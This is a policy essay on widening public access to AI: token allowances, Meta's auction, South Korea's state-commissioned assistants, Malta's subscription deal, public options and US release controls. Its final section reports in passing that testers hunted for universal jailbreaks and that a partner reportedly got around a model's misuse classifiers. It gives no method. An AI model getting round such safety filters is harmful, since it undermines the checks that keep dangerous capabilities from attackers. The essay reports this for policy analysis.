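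In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI put access to AI on a par with literacy or electricity, according to The Decoder. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, reports that the paper suggested subsidizing access and mentioned schools, libraries and underserved communities. The paper then asked governments to support the energy infrastructure that AI needs. OpenAI could benefit from both selling the subsidized service and using the subsidized power. The company called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offered researchers grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models.

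OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), addressed to G20 ministers in September, is more ambitious. It proposes putting agents "within reach of every person" through schools, libraries and small-business programmes, and giving entrepreneurs compute credits. In April, OpenAI played down the need for access to the most powerful models, but by September it was warning that AI could entrench the largest institutions if no one else could afford the most capable agents.

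OpenAI supports this warning with data on its business customers. In June 2026, an active user at a firm in the top tenth for AI use generated 8.3 times as many output tokens as one at a typical firm, up from 2.6 times in January. But OpenAI attributes the gap partly to tools, training and the way firms organize work, none of which an allowance of tokens would supply.

Critics doubt the company's motives. *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who called the April paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". The April paper did propose shifting taxes towards capital gains and corporate income, which would cost OpenAI's owners money, but it named no corporate tax rate. OpenAI's interest in a subsidy does not make the idea wrong, but it is a reason to ask whether recipients could spend the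 subsidy with a competitor.

### A federal "Token Floor"

Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, proposes an allowance called the "Token Floor". Congress would set up an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would negotiate bulk purchases from certified AI providers. Every American would receive tokens each month to spend on any certified model. The money would come either from a charge on the revenue of large frontier AI companies or from the Universal Service Fund, which now supports telephone and internet access. Frazier does not say how many tokens people would get, whether they could sell them or what the scheme would cost.

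Frazier's example is Maria, an imaginary restaurant owner in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord, insurer and main competitor use AI against her interests, while her free chatbot stops after five exchanges. With the Token Floor, she could get legal help, business planning and translation. The example is less persuasive now that ChatGPT offers free users unlimited text chat. It would be stronger if Maria reached a limit on agent use halfway through preparing her insurance appeal.

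He objects that Altman's proposal would put a single company in control. The Token Floor is clearly better on this point, because if Maria can move her allowance, a provider that cuts its limits or raises its prices risks losing her. But a token is a poor unit for an allowance that works across providers, because token prices differ enormously between models.

### Zuckerberg's auction

In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg set out a plan to offer free versions of the company's AI to billions of people and sell additional computing power through a "dynamic auction mechanism". He promises that this will give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". He does not explain the auction's rules, set a minimum for the free version or say whether people could resell what they buy.

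In one common kind of auction, the highest bidders win and all pay the highest losing bid. Suppose Meta can run three jobs at a busy hour. A law firm bids $90, $70 and $50 for three jobs, a clinic bids $40 for one, and a student bids $5 for one. The firm wins all three and pays $40 for each. At four in the morning, Meta has room for six jobs, so all five bids win and the price falls to whatever minimum Meta sets. The student benefits from the lower price only if the work can wait until then, which may not be possible the day before an exam.

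An auction therefore makes good use of idle chips, and people with flexible work could get more AI for their money than at a fixed price. But it measures value by what people will pay. The technology blogger Jeremy Daly makes this objection and adds that billions of people using one company's agents would depend heavily on that company. A government could reduce the advantage of wealth by giving everyone the same number of credits to bid with and reserving part of the capacity for bids made in credits.

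Zuckerberg's best argument for wide access is hard to reconcile with Meta's auction. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. That follows only if the lawyers are about equally good. In the auction, the richer side could buy more computing power for its lawyer.

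Meta also has a commercial reason to offer free access. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* puts the company's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion a quarter. A free agent that billions of people use every day could be valuable to an advertising business even if few of them bid for more.

### Computing power for researchers

Governments also give computing power to selected projects. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the US National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, lets researchers apply for computing time, data and models contributed by federal agencies and companies. A 2024 California AI safety bill included plans for a similar public cluster, CalCompute, for researchers, startups and community groups. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A 2025 state law revived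 the plan by setting up a group to design the cluster.

These programmes avoid several problems of a personal allowance. The government can ask what a project is for, require the researchers to publish and stop paying when the project ends. Recipients cannot sell the time they are given. But the programmes do not help Maria, and somebody has to judge the applications, which makes sense for a $50,000 research project but not for a $20 account.

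| Proposal | What people get | Who pays | Who supplies it | Can they sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Universal basic compute** (Altman, 2024) | A share of a model's computing power | Not stated | Presumably OpenAI | Yes |
| **Public wealth fund** (OpenAI, 2026) | Returns on shares | Partly AI companies | A public fund | Not stated |
| **Right to AI** (OpenAI, 2025–26) | Useful free tools, later also wider access to agents | Companies, with public subsidies | AI companies | No |
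| **Token Floor** (Frazier, 2026) | Monthly tokens | AI companies or the Universal Service Fund | Any certified provider | Not stated |
| **Free tier and auction** (Zuckerberg, 2026) | A free version, with more for the highest bidders | Meta and paying users | Meta | Not stated |
| **NAIRR and CalCompute** | Computing time for approved projects | Mostly governments, with company contributions to NAIRR | Public and private computing centres | No |

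### Designing an allowance

A government could count an allowance in tokens, money or hours. Because Astra's tokens cost a hundred times as much as Luna's, two people with the same number of tokens could cost the government very different amounts. OpenAI argues that tokens measure a model's activity, not the value of its work, since a team of agents may use more tokens and still finish a job more cheaply.

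An allowance in money solves this problem because each person can choose between a little use of a strong model and a lot of use of a weak one. The table shows what $20 would buy at OpenAI's token prices. A short question has 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, and the large agent job is the night of contract reading described earlier.

| | Luna | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short questions** | 57,000 | 2,900 | 570 |
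| **Large agent jobs** | 27 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

An allowance in hours is easier to understand, but an hour of agent time could mean one agent or fifty, and a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one. A money credit is the most practical choice. People would need a rough cost estimate before each job, because few can guess how many tokens an agent will use.

**Resale.** Letting people sell their credits respects their priorities, but it removes most of the reasons for giving credits instead of cash. It would also reward anyone who could claim allowances under false names. A ban would be hard to enforce because AI use, unlike an operation, can be passed on to someone else. Anyone can run a neighbour's request and send back the answer. A sensible rule would forbid commercial trading and ignore favours within a family.

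Sharp and colleagues warn that guaranteeing access through a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition. Certifying providers lets several companies take part while holding them to rules on privacy, security and published usage limits. If the rules are expensive to follow, though, only the largest companies will qualify. Companies that run open-weight models should be eligible too, since they can offer the same model at competing prices. People also need to be able to move their files and chat history between providers, as Lehane proposed, or few will switch.

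As prices fall, an allowance of a fixed sum of money buys more use of a model of any given ability, but it may buy less use of the best model. A government that wants people to keep up could instead guarantee access to a model no more than six months behind the frontier. Amazon's Ergo was about that far behind in December 2026, and because its weights were open, several companies could have met the standard by offering it. An independent body would have to measure the lag, because companies would otherwise choose the tests that suited them.

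**Who qualifies.** Limiting the allowance to people who need help would cost less than giving it to everyone, but it would miss some of the people it is meant for. If 30 per cent of adults qualified for a $20 plan, the scheme would cost at most $19 billion a year. If only half of them signed up, as happened with the American broadband subsidy, it would cost half as much. Automatically enrolling people who already receive other benefits would raise that share. An income test would still exclude some people who need better access, such as a freelancer who earns slightly too much and has no employer to pay for an agent.

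### What it would cost in the United States

The simplest estimate is

yearly cost = number of adults × share who enrol × monthly price × 12

Enrolling all 265 million adults would cost about $64 billion a year for a $20-a-month plan, or $25 billion for an $8-a-month plan. The Universal Service Fund, one of Frazier's two funding sources, has recently spent roughly $8.5 billion a year on rural networks, schools, libraries, rural health care and discounts for poor households. The $20 plan would cost more than seven times that amount, and the $8 plan about three times. If the government closed all the fund's existing programmes and divided the money equally, each adult would get about $2.70 a month.

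Frazier's other proposed source of funding, a charge on AI companies, would also have to be large. Raising $25 billion from $100 billion of revenue would take a 25 per cent charge. The companies would probably pass some of it on to their other customers, so a small business might pay more for its agents to help fund its owner's allowance.

Bulk prices and incomplete take-up could reduce the bill considerably. The discounts in the table are illustrations, since no government has negotiated them.

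| Scheme | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Every adult gets a $20 plan | $64 billion |
| Half of adults enrol in the $20 plan | $32 billion |
| Half enrol, and the government pays $12 instead of $20 | $19 billion |
| Every adult gets an $8 plan | $25 billion |
| Half enrol, and the government pays $5 instead of $8 | $8 billion |

The cheapest of these proposals would fit within a budget the size of the Universal Service Fund's, but it might buy very little, since the $8 ChatGPT Go plan has no stronger model than the free version. An $8 credit at token prices would pay for about 1,100 short questions to Sol, a much stronger model. If the government wants people to have a better model, it should therefore buy use by the token or negotiate a new plan rather than hand out the cheapest subscription.

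Paying only for use would save money too. If half of adults enrolled and used an average of $6 of a $20 monthly credit, the cost would be about $9.5 billion a year. Buying each of them a $20 monthly plan would cost more than three times as much, partly for accounts that people seldom opened. But those who enrol are likely to be the heaviest AI users, so average use could be higher than a survey of the whole population would suggest.

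Agents could raise the cost much further if the allowance had no limit. If a tenth of adults, or 26.5 million people, each ran one large agent job a week, the yearly cost would be about $1 billion on Luna, $21 billion on Sol and $103 billion on Astra. A monthly credit of $20 per person would cap the government's spending, but it would cover only about a quarter of one such job on Astra.

Giving every American adult the best assistant, through a $200-a-month plan, would cost $636 billion a year at list prices, and large companies could still buy more. There may not be enough chips to supply everyone. Anthropic appeared to be worried about capacity in July 2026, when only a small minority of Americans paid for any AI plan.

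## Governments as suppliers and buyers: South Korea, Malta and the public option

Two governments announced national schemes in 2026 that would cost far less than buying everyone the best assistant. South Korea has commissioned a new service from three groups of Korean companies and promises all 51 million residents unlimited use of it. Malta gives each resident who finishes a short course a year's subscription to an American company's assistant.

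### What South Korea has commissioned

South Korea's science ministry announced "AI for All" on 13 July 2026. The service aims to reduce reliance on foreign AI and narrow the digital divide, according to *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026), an article on the government's website. Koh points out that foreign companies tightly limit their free versions and can raise prices or end a service whenever they like.

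The service had not opened by 2 December, when the companies were still doing their final checks, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). There are therefore plans and budgets to judge, but no results.

In August, the ministry chose the SK Telecom, KT and Kakao consortia from six applicants (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). It kept the applicants' scores secret at their request. SK Telecom and KT are phone companies, and Kakao runs KakaoTalk, a messaging app that Koreans use daily.

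| | SK Telecom | KT | Kakao |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Service** | A.ll | EeumCube | Dr. TalkTalk |
| **Main ways to reach it** | Phone calls and text messages | The Daum web portal, partner apps and television | KakaoTalk |
| **Own model** | A.X K2 | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 | Kanana |
| **Other companies' models** | Solar Open 2, Motif 3, K-EXAONE 2.0 | Solar Pro 4, Motif 3 | EXAONE, K-EXAONE 2.0 |
| **Planned tasks** | Official certificates, hospital bookings, calls to shops and offices | Comparing products, finding homes, pointing out public benefits | Applications, bookings, shopping and payments |

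SK Telecom's plan is the most focused on people who don't use AI. They will be able to call or text a number and get an answer without installing anything, according to Choi and Yoon (2026) in *전화·포털·카톡 'AI비서' 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건*. That could help older people who find apps difficult. It will do less for people who see no use for an assistant, who were the largest group of American non-users.

Choi and Yoon report that the companies will start with general chatbots and, from 2027, connect specialized agents, such as one that books train tickets. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, expects the finished version at the end of that year.

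The ministry also decides whose models the companies may use. At least half of the models in each service must be Korean ones that their makers trained independently, and at least 30 per cent of use must go to Korean models from other companies. The second rule spreads the work among smaller developers, but it also helped deter a strong candidate. Naver, which runs Korea's largest mobile platform and has its own model, considered joining but stayed out. Nam reports that it was worried about the tight timetable, having to use competitors' models and a poor return on its investment.

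### How many people 512 chips can serve

The government is supplying the consortia with 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips this year. The top-ranked applicant gets 256 and the others 128 each, according to Ahn and Jung (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수*.

In July, when the ministry was planning to give each operator 256 chips, Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, estimated how many people that number could serve. The estimate starts from an Nvidia benchmark in which one B200 writes about 10,000 tokens a second with Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights). Each user asks four questions a day and gets 500 tokens in reply to each, which makes 2,000 tokens. At the busiest moment, demand is six times the daily average. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

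daily users = (chips × tokens per second × 86,400) / (tokens per user per day × peak ratio)

= (256 × 10,000 × 86,400) / (2,000 × 6) ≈ 18.4 million

All 512 chips could serve 36.9 million people. That would be plenty, since the government estimates that 23 million Koreans use generative AI now and most of them use foreign services.

An agent that writes 200,000 tokens a day uses a hundred times as many as the person with four questions, so the same chips could serve only a hundredth as many people if everyone used such an agent. That is not an unusually large amount, since the night of contract reading described earlier produced half a million tokens of output.

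| Chips | Chat, at 2,000 tokens a day | Agents, at 200,000 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 18.4 million people | 184,000 people |
| 512 | 36.9 million people | 369,000 people |
| 2,000 | 144 million people | 1.4 million people |

The last row shows the government's plan for 2027. Seo (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*, reports that the budget proposal gives the service 250 billion won, enough to rent about 2,000 B200s and cover its other costs. A ministry official said this would serve about 10 million people a day.

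The official's figure allows for 5,000 users per chip, far fewer than the 72,000 that Nam's assumptions allow. If the chips ran at the benchmark speed, each of the 10 million users could have 28,800 tokens a day, or about 58 answers of the length Nam assumes. The ministry may expect long conversations, some use of agents, or models that run much more slowly than Llama 3.3. At 5,000 users per chip, the 512 chips available at launch would serve only 2.6 million people a day, about one resident in twenty.

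SK Telecom's A.X K2 is likely to be slower than Llama 3.3 because it has 688 billion parameters, almost ten times as many. It need not be ten times slower, since many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. But if it ran at a fifth of the benchmark speed, 512 chips would serve 7.4 million people instead of 36.9 million.

Dividing the chips among consortia could also cause shortages. A consortium with 128 chips could serve 9.2 million people on Nam's assumptions, or 640,000 on the ministry's. If most of the country tried the assistant inside KakaoTalk in the first week, Kakao could run out of capacity while another consortium had chips to spare. The ministry expects the companies to add their own computing power, which would help.

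Scheduling agents' work for off-peak hours is the cheapest way to serve more people with the same chips. People want answers to questions at once, but they can often wait until morning for an agent to finish a long job. If operators spread agents' work evenly over the day and night, peak demand would fall from six times the average to the average itself, and 512 chips could run agents for 2.2 million people instead of 369,000.

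An "unlimited" service therefore cannot give everyone as much as they want of its best model. When a free service has more demand than capacity, people wait longer, or the operator gives them shorter answers or a smaller model. SK Telecom could easily switch users to a smaller model, since it has developed one with only 7 billion parameters alongside its very large ones. With a message limit, people at least know when they have run out, whereas someone whose question quietly goes to a weaker model may just conclude that the assistant is bad. The ministry could prevent this by requiring operators to show which model gave each answer and to publish their waiting times.

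### Free, refunded or paid

At 1,450 won to the dollar, 250 billion won is about $170 million, or $17 per person per year for 10 million daily users. That is less than the price of one month of ChatGPT Plus. The true cost is higher because the state will pay only part of it and the companies must pay the rest.

It is unclear how the companies will make money from the project. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, said in July that the state would carry the early risk and withdraw once the market could support itself (Choi, 2026, *靑 김용범 "모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장"*). But the project also promises free use, and Choi and Yoon list staying free after state support ends among its unsolved problems. The companies could sell advertising, take a commission on bookings and purchases, or charge for a better version, which would give Korea access tiers again.

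President Lee Jae Myung reopened the question of price on 1 December, two weeks before the launch. He told his cabinet that free use was not desirable, because people place little value on free things, and asked for a method that would be neither free nor a burden. Choi (2026), in *李 "무료 반대"…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*, describes two possibilities. People might pay a fee and get it back, perhaps in the vouchers that Korean towns issue for use in local shops. Or the government might give people AI vouchers and let the companies compete for them.

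The refund is the weaker idea. If people get back everything they pay, the fee raises no money, and anyone who struggles with online payments or forgets to claim the refund loses out. Those are often the people the phone service is supposed to reach.

There is a better argument for vouchers. Lee said, correctly, that companies with a guaranteed operating subsidy have no reason to work hard, and vouchers would pay only the companies that people choose. The scheme would resemble Frazier's Token Floor with three suppliers. Letting people also spend the vouchers on ChatGPT or Claude would expose the Korean services to much stronger competition, but it would send public money abroad and defeat the aim of relying less on foreign AI.

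Lee also proposed a "data dividend" that would reward people more the more they used the service, since their use helps improve it. Song (2026), in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*, quotes him comparing the public to the fans who made the pop group BTS. The service's chips are scarce, yet the dividend would pay people to use more computing power, even if they left an agent running on pointless work to collect the money. It would also favour confident users over the beginners the project wants to attract. A reward for reporting mistakes would produce more useful data and need fewer chips.

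### Are the Korean models frontier models?

Bae told the same cabinet meeting that the service had reached 90 per cent of the performance of foreign companies' paid versions. He argued that offering another ordinary free chatbot would be pointless, and that the service's appeal was that it came close to a paid one at no charge.

As Song reports it, the claim includes no test or named competitor, and both matter a great deal. In the earlier example of a 50-step job, a model that got each step right 99 per cent of the time completed the job 61 per cent of the time. With nine-tenths of that accuracy, or about 89 per cent per step, it would complete the job 0.3 per cent of the time (0.89⁵⁰). A model with 90 per cent of the performance could therefore be nearly as useful to someone who wants a letter explained, but almost useless to someone who wants an agent to build an application.

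The ministry's budget suggests it does not think Korea has frontier models yet. Seo reports that the ministry wants to spend 5.6 trillion won in 2027 on top-level models and technology so that Korea can compete with the global frontier. More than two-thirds of that is for about 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips. Critics have said that the present programme, which divides its chips among several companies and eliminates some of those companies at each stage, is too slow to catch up.

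AI for All is therefore a plan to give everyone a useful assistant. Korean freelancers who need the strongest agent will still have to buy it from an American company, and some Koreans may even lose free access to foreign models. SK Telecom's assistant, A., already has more than 10 million monthly users. According to *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (Nam, 2026), the company will turn A. into A.ll and remove its chatbot that runs on foreign models.

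The change also makes the project's target nearly meaningless. The government wants at least 10 million monthly users, according to *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표* (Park, 2026). If the users of A. stay after the name change, SK Telecom could reach that number without anyone in Korea starting to use AI.

### Malta's year of ChatGPT Plus

Malta offers better-known models to fewer people for a shorter time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with the Maltese government that lets people who complete an AI course use ChatGPT Plus for a year without paying. They can instead choose a Microsoft subscription that includes its Copilot assistant. According to Thian's *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*, the course is online, takes about two hours and is available in Maltese and English. Residents aged 14 and over sign up with their national digital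 identity.

The course teaches people what AI can and cannot do, which a subscription alone would not, and it screens out anyone unwilling to spend two hours to get the subscription. This should reduce the number of unused accounts. However, people who choose to take an online AI course are probably more interested in AI and more comfortable with computers than those who don't, so the requirement may also exclude many of the people with the most to learn.

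Take-up was quick at first. The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for 'AI għal Kulħadd' programme* (2026) reports that over 29,000 people had registered within seven weeks and that 15,839 of them had finished and received a subscription. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma' OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports that about 50,000 had applied and about 32,000 had finished by 3 November.

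Registrations fell from more than 4,000 a week in the first seven weeks to about 1,250 a week over the next seventeen, while the share of registrants who had finished the course rose from 55 to 64 per cent. Malta has roughly 570,000 residents, so about 9 per cent had registered and 6 per cent had earned a subscription. That is a good result for a voluntary course in under six months, but it is far short of the ChatGPT Plus for "all citizens" that OpenAI promised in its headline.

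These figures count certificates, so they don't show how many people already had an assistant, how many were already paying for one, or how many still use the one they chose. Some may have chosen Microsoft's plan for Word and online storage. A short survey of the 32,000 and a matched group who had never applied would answer most of these questions.

Nobody outside the government and the companies can judge the price. Silvio Schembri, the minister in charge, refused to publish Malta's agreement with OpenAI because it contains commercially sensitive information. He offered to show it in confidence to Darren Carabott, the opposition member of parliament who had asked for it. At the American list price, 32,000 subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus would cost $7.7 million. Malta may have paid far less, because a national launch is valuable publicity for OpenAI. A published price would give other governments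 a starting point for their own negotiations, which is presumably one reason for keeping it secret.

The earliest subscriptions will run out in mid-2027. Unless the government buys another year, people can then pay about $20 a month themselves or go back to a free account. Someone who returns to free ChatGPT keeps unlimited text chat but loses Sol and the small allowance of Astra. If a tenth of the 32,000 kept ChatGPT Plus at list price, OpenAI would receive about $770,000 a year.

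The government would also negotiate a renewal from a weaker position than it had in 2026, because tens of thousands of voters would be used to one company's product and would have their files and past chats in it. The best time to secure a renewal price and the right to move data to another provider was before the first course opened. The agreement is secret, so voters cannot tell whether Malta secured either.

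### Commissioning and buying compared

| | South Korea | Malta |
|---|---|---|
| **What the state does** | Commissions a service and supplies chips | Provides commercial subscriptions |
| **Who can have it** | Every resident | Residents aged 14 and over who finish a course |
| **Models** | Korean models, behind the frontier | Those in ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft's Copilot |
| **Limit on use** | None stated, but the number of chips is fixed | The ordinary limits of the plan |
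| **Public cost** | 250 billion won proposed for 2027 | Not published |
| **How long it lasts** | Until the companies can manage without state support | One year per person |

Commissioning a service costs less per person when very many people each use it a little. At list price, Korea's $170 million would buy a year of ChatGPT Plus for only about 700,000 people, or 1.4 per cent of the population. Buying is quicker and less risky for a small country, which could not spread the cost of developing a service over enough users. It also gives people models that a national project might take years to match.

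When a state buys fixed-price subscriptions, the company pays for heavy users, up to the limits of the plan. If the state supplies its own chips instead, it has to predict heavy use itself, and it could badly misjudge how much computing it needs because running agents takes a hundred times as much as chatting. A country could combine the two by commissioning a basic chatbot for everyone and buying a limited number of frontier subscriptions for people who can show a need, such as apprentices in technical trades or unemployed programmers.

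Many other government deals look similar but have a different purpose. OpenAI says it works with Estonia and Greece on their education systems, which covers schools rather than the whole population. In August 2025, the US federal purchasing programme OneGov obtained ChatGPT for government agencies at $1 per agency for a year, and California has made its own arrangements for state staff. These US deals are for public employees. Other citizens get no access through them and benefit only if government offices answer letters faster or make fewer mistakes. The $1 price also does not indicate what access for everyone would cost, because a company may accept a loss for a year to win a large customer.

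### The case for a public option

South Korea's service is a public option because people can still use ChatGPT instead. The Korean government intends to withdraw once the market works, whereas the Public AI Network would make public funding permanent.

The economic argument is that a decent public assistant limits how poor companies can make their cheap versions. In the earlier example, a company charged one professional $180 for a full version and four students $10 each for a basic one, which it kept poor so that the professional would not switch to it. Suppose a public body offers the improved basic version at its cost of $7. Each student values it at $16 and so gains $9. The professional values it at $80 and could gain $73 by switching, so the company has to cut the price of the full version from $180 to $127 to keep the sale.

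| | Company's profit | Professional's gain | Students' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's two tiers | $197 | $20 | $0 | $217 |
| Full version at $127, public version at $7 | $112 | $73 | $36 | $221 |

The public version helps all the customers, including the professional, who never uses it. But the total rises by only $4, and nearly all of the customers' gain comes out of the company's profit. If the company needed more than $112 a month to recover the cost of developing its model, it would not build the full version, and the professional would have only the public one. A public option does the most good where weak competition lets companies earn large profits. Those who see AI as a natural monopoly and those who don't disagree about whether AI is such a market.

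The security technologist Bruce Schneier makes a political argument for publicly built AI models. People increasingly rely on AI for advice and let it act for them, and a company may steer them towards whatever earns it the most. A public body that built a model would answer to voters instead of shareholders, and people could compare commercial models with the public one. A government may also want to steer answers, so this benefit depends on how independent the public body is.

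Switzerland has tried a cheaper form of public provision: it paid to develop a model and left inference to others. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model in two sizes, along with its training methods and data. Anyone can run it, check how it was trained or build a service on it, so this is the part of AI that comes closest to a public good. At release, Apertus was well behind the frontier, and it did not come with an account for every Swiss resident.

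Providing inference as well would not be very expensive if people only chatted. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, the same as the Llama model in Nam's estimate of 72,000 daily users per chip. At that rate, about 125 B200s could serve all 9 million Swiss residents, compared with 1,800 at the Korean ministry's figure of 5,000 users per chip. This gap is a reason to measure real use in one canton before renting chips for the whole country.

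### Cost, quality and crowding out

Cost is a much stronger objection to building national models than to providing access. The Korean proposal allocates about 22 won to top-level models and technology for every won it allocates to AI for All. Haggard (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, calls the project Seoul's most ambitious industrial policy bet in a generation, and most of the spending should be judged as industrial policy. It may be worthwhile for national security or exports, but access alone cannot justify it, because a government that only wanted a good free assistant could rent chips and run the best available open-weight model, whoever made it.

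The requirement to use Korean models also has some value for users. A foreign company cannot withdraw these models. A model trained on Korean text and connected to Korean government offices may also handle a request for a residence certificate better than a stronger foreign one. The ministry could test this by giving the same Korean tasks to the three services and to free ChatGPT, and publishing the results each quarter.

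A public assistant's quality is difficult to maintain after launch. An assistant that was good in 2026 will look poor by 2028 unless someone keeps paying for new models, and an election or a tight budget can interrupt that funding. People who can afford better will then leave, and those who remain have less influence over the budget. Requiring public bodies to use the service themselves would help, because officials would notice when it got worse.

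**Crowding out** means that a subsidized service drives away private ones that people would have preferred. Naver already offers free AI on its own platforms and will now compete with three companies that have government chips. Pickle, an agent from a Korean startup in Silicon Valley, books restaurants and phones customer service lines, and it gained more than 400,000 monthly users in just over 40 days without state help. But it faces a harder problem than Naver does. Nam reports that several organizations have restricted such agents over concerns about identity checks, personal data and who is responsible for mistakes. Korea's national railway company is among those that have blocked Pickle.

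Those concerns are reasonable, and they also apply to government-backed agents. The agency that manages AI for All plans to add train booking to it in 2027. If the railway accepts bookings from the public agent and refuses them from Pickle, people will switch for a reason unrelated to quality. Opening the connection to any agent that passes the same security test would protect passengers and let them choose which agent to use. The agency plans to let outside developers add agents to the public platform, but a startup would then depend on three larger competitors to reach its customers.

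Haggard's main criticism is that Korea has not yet built the capacity to evaluate how AI affects hiring, credit and public services. A government can decide to launch a service, he argues, but whether people benefit depends on how AI changes their work. Launching chatbots for everyone on the same day makes the effects harder to measure, because it leaves no comparison group. The rollout of agents offers another chance to measure them, because even 2,000 chips would support heavy agent use by only about 1.4 million people, and the ministry will have to decide who gets access first. A lottery among volunteers would be fair, and a year later the ministry could compare winners and losers on earnings, exam results and dealings with public offices to see whether the agents had helped.

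## The risks of wider access and of public control

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not sell to the public at any price, whereas plans to give everyone AI assistance mostly assume that price keeps people from the best models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The same ability can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them.

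Charging more for access would not keep criminals out. A gang that expects to extort $5 million from a hospital can outbid the hospital's IT department. A tax equal to the harm would work only if the AI company knew which customers would do harm, and in that case it could refuse them.

Anthropic chose customers for Mythos Preview based on what they protect. It gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organizations.

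### Filtering requests instead of people

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but it adds classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It admitted that the classifiers also flagged harmless requests, and that most biology and chemistry questions would go to the weaker model for now.

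Most of the people a filter interrupts have done nothing wrong, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of every million sessions are malicious, and the filter stops 99 of them while interrupting 40,000 sessions in all. The other 39,901 interrupted sessions are harmless. A tenant asking about a lease will hardly ever be interrupted, but a biology student or a hospital's security officer may be interrupted every day. The company can loosen the filter for everyone, which lets more attackers through, or it can check who people are and loosen it only for those it trusts.

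Misuse is therefore a weak objection to giving everyone a useful assistant, or even to giving most people a frontier model, but a much stronger one to giving everyone the unfiltered version. This reasoning assumes that the filters work. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards on any request, in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one. But three days after the release, the US government acted as if the filters were not good enough.

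### The US government's part in releases

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which called for a voluntary framework in which developers would let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The government would also help choose those partners. The order says it does not authorize any compulsory licensing.

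On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Rozenshtein adds that the United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that the government then relented in stages.

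| Date in 2026 | Who could use Anthropic's newest models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Launch partners and over 40 other organizations (Mythos Preview) |
| 9 June | Everyone (Fable 5), and approved organizations (Mythos 5) |
| 13 June | Nobody |
| 26 June | Selected large American companies and agencies (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | Everyone again (Fable 5) |

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said a trusted partner had got around Fable's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Outsiders could not tell who was right, because the government published no standard that Fable had failed to meet.

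OpenAI got similar treatment without a formal order. It released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and the government cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because every company saw what happened to Anthropic. The leading companies agreed to the framework in August, but the government does not plan to publish it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

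The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and refuse the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have no way to check. The danger comes more from this secrecy than from the power to control access. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that governments should be able to block dangerous models, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. A law could provide both safeguards, along with a right to challenge a ban in court.

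### A proposal to grade access by capability

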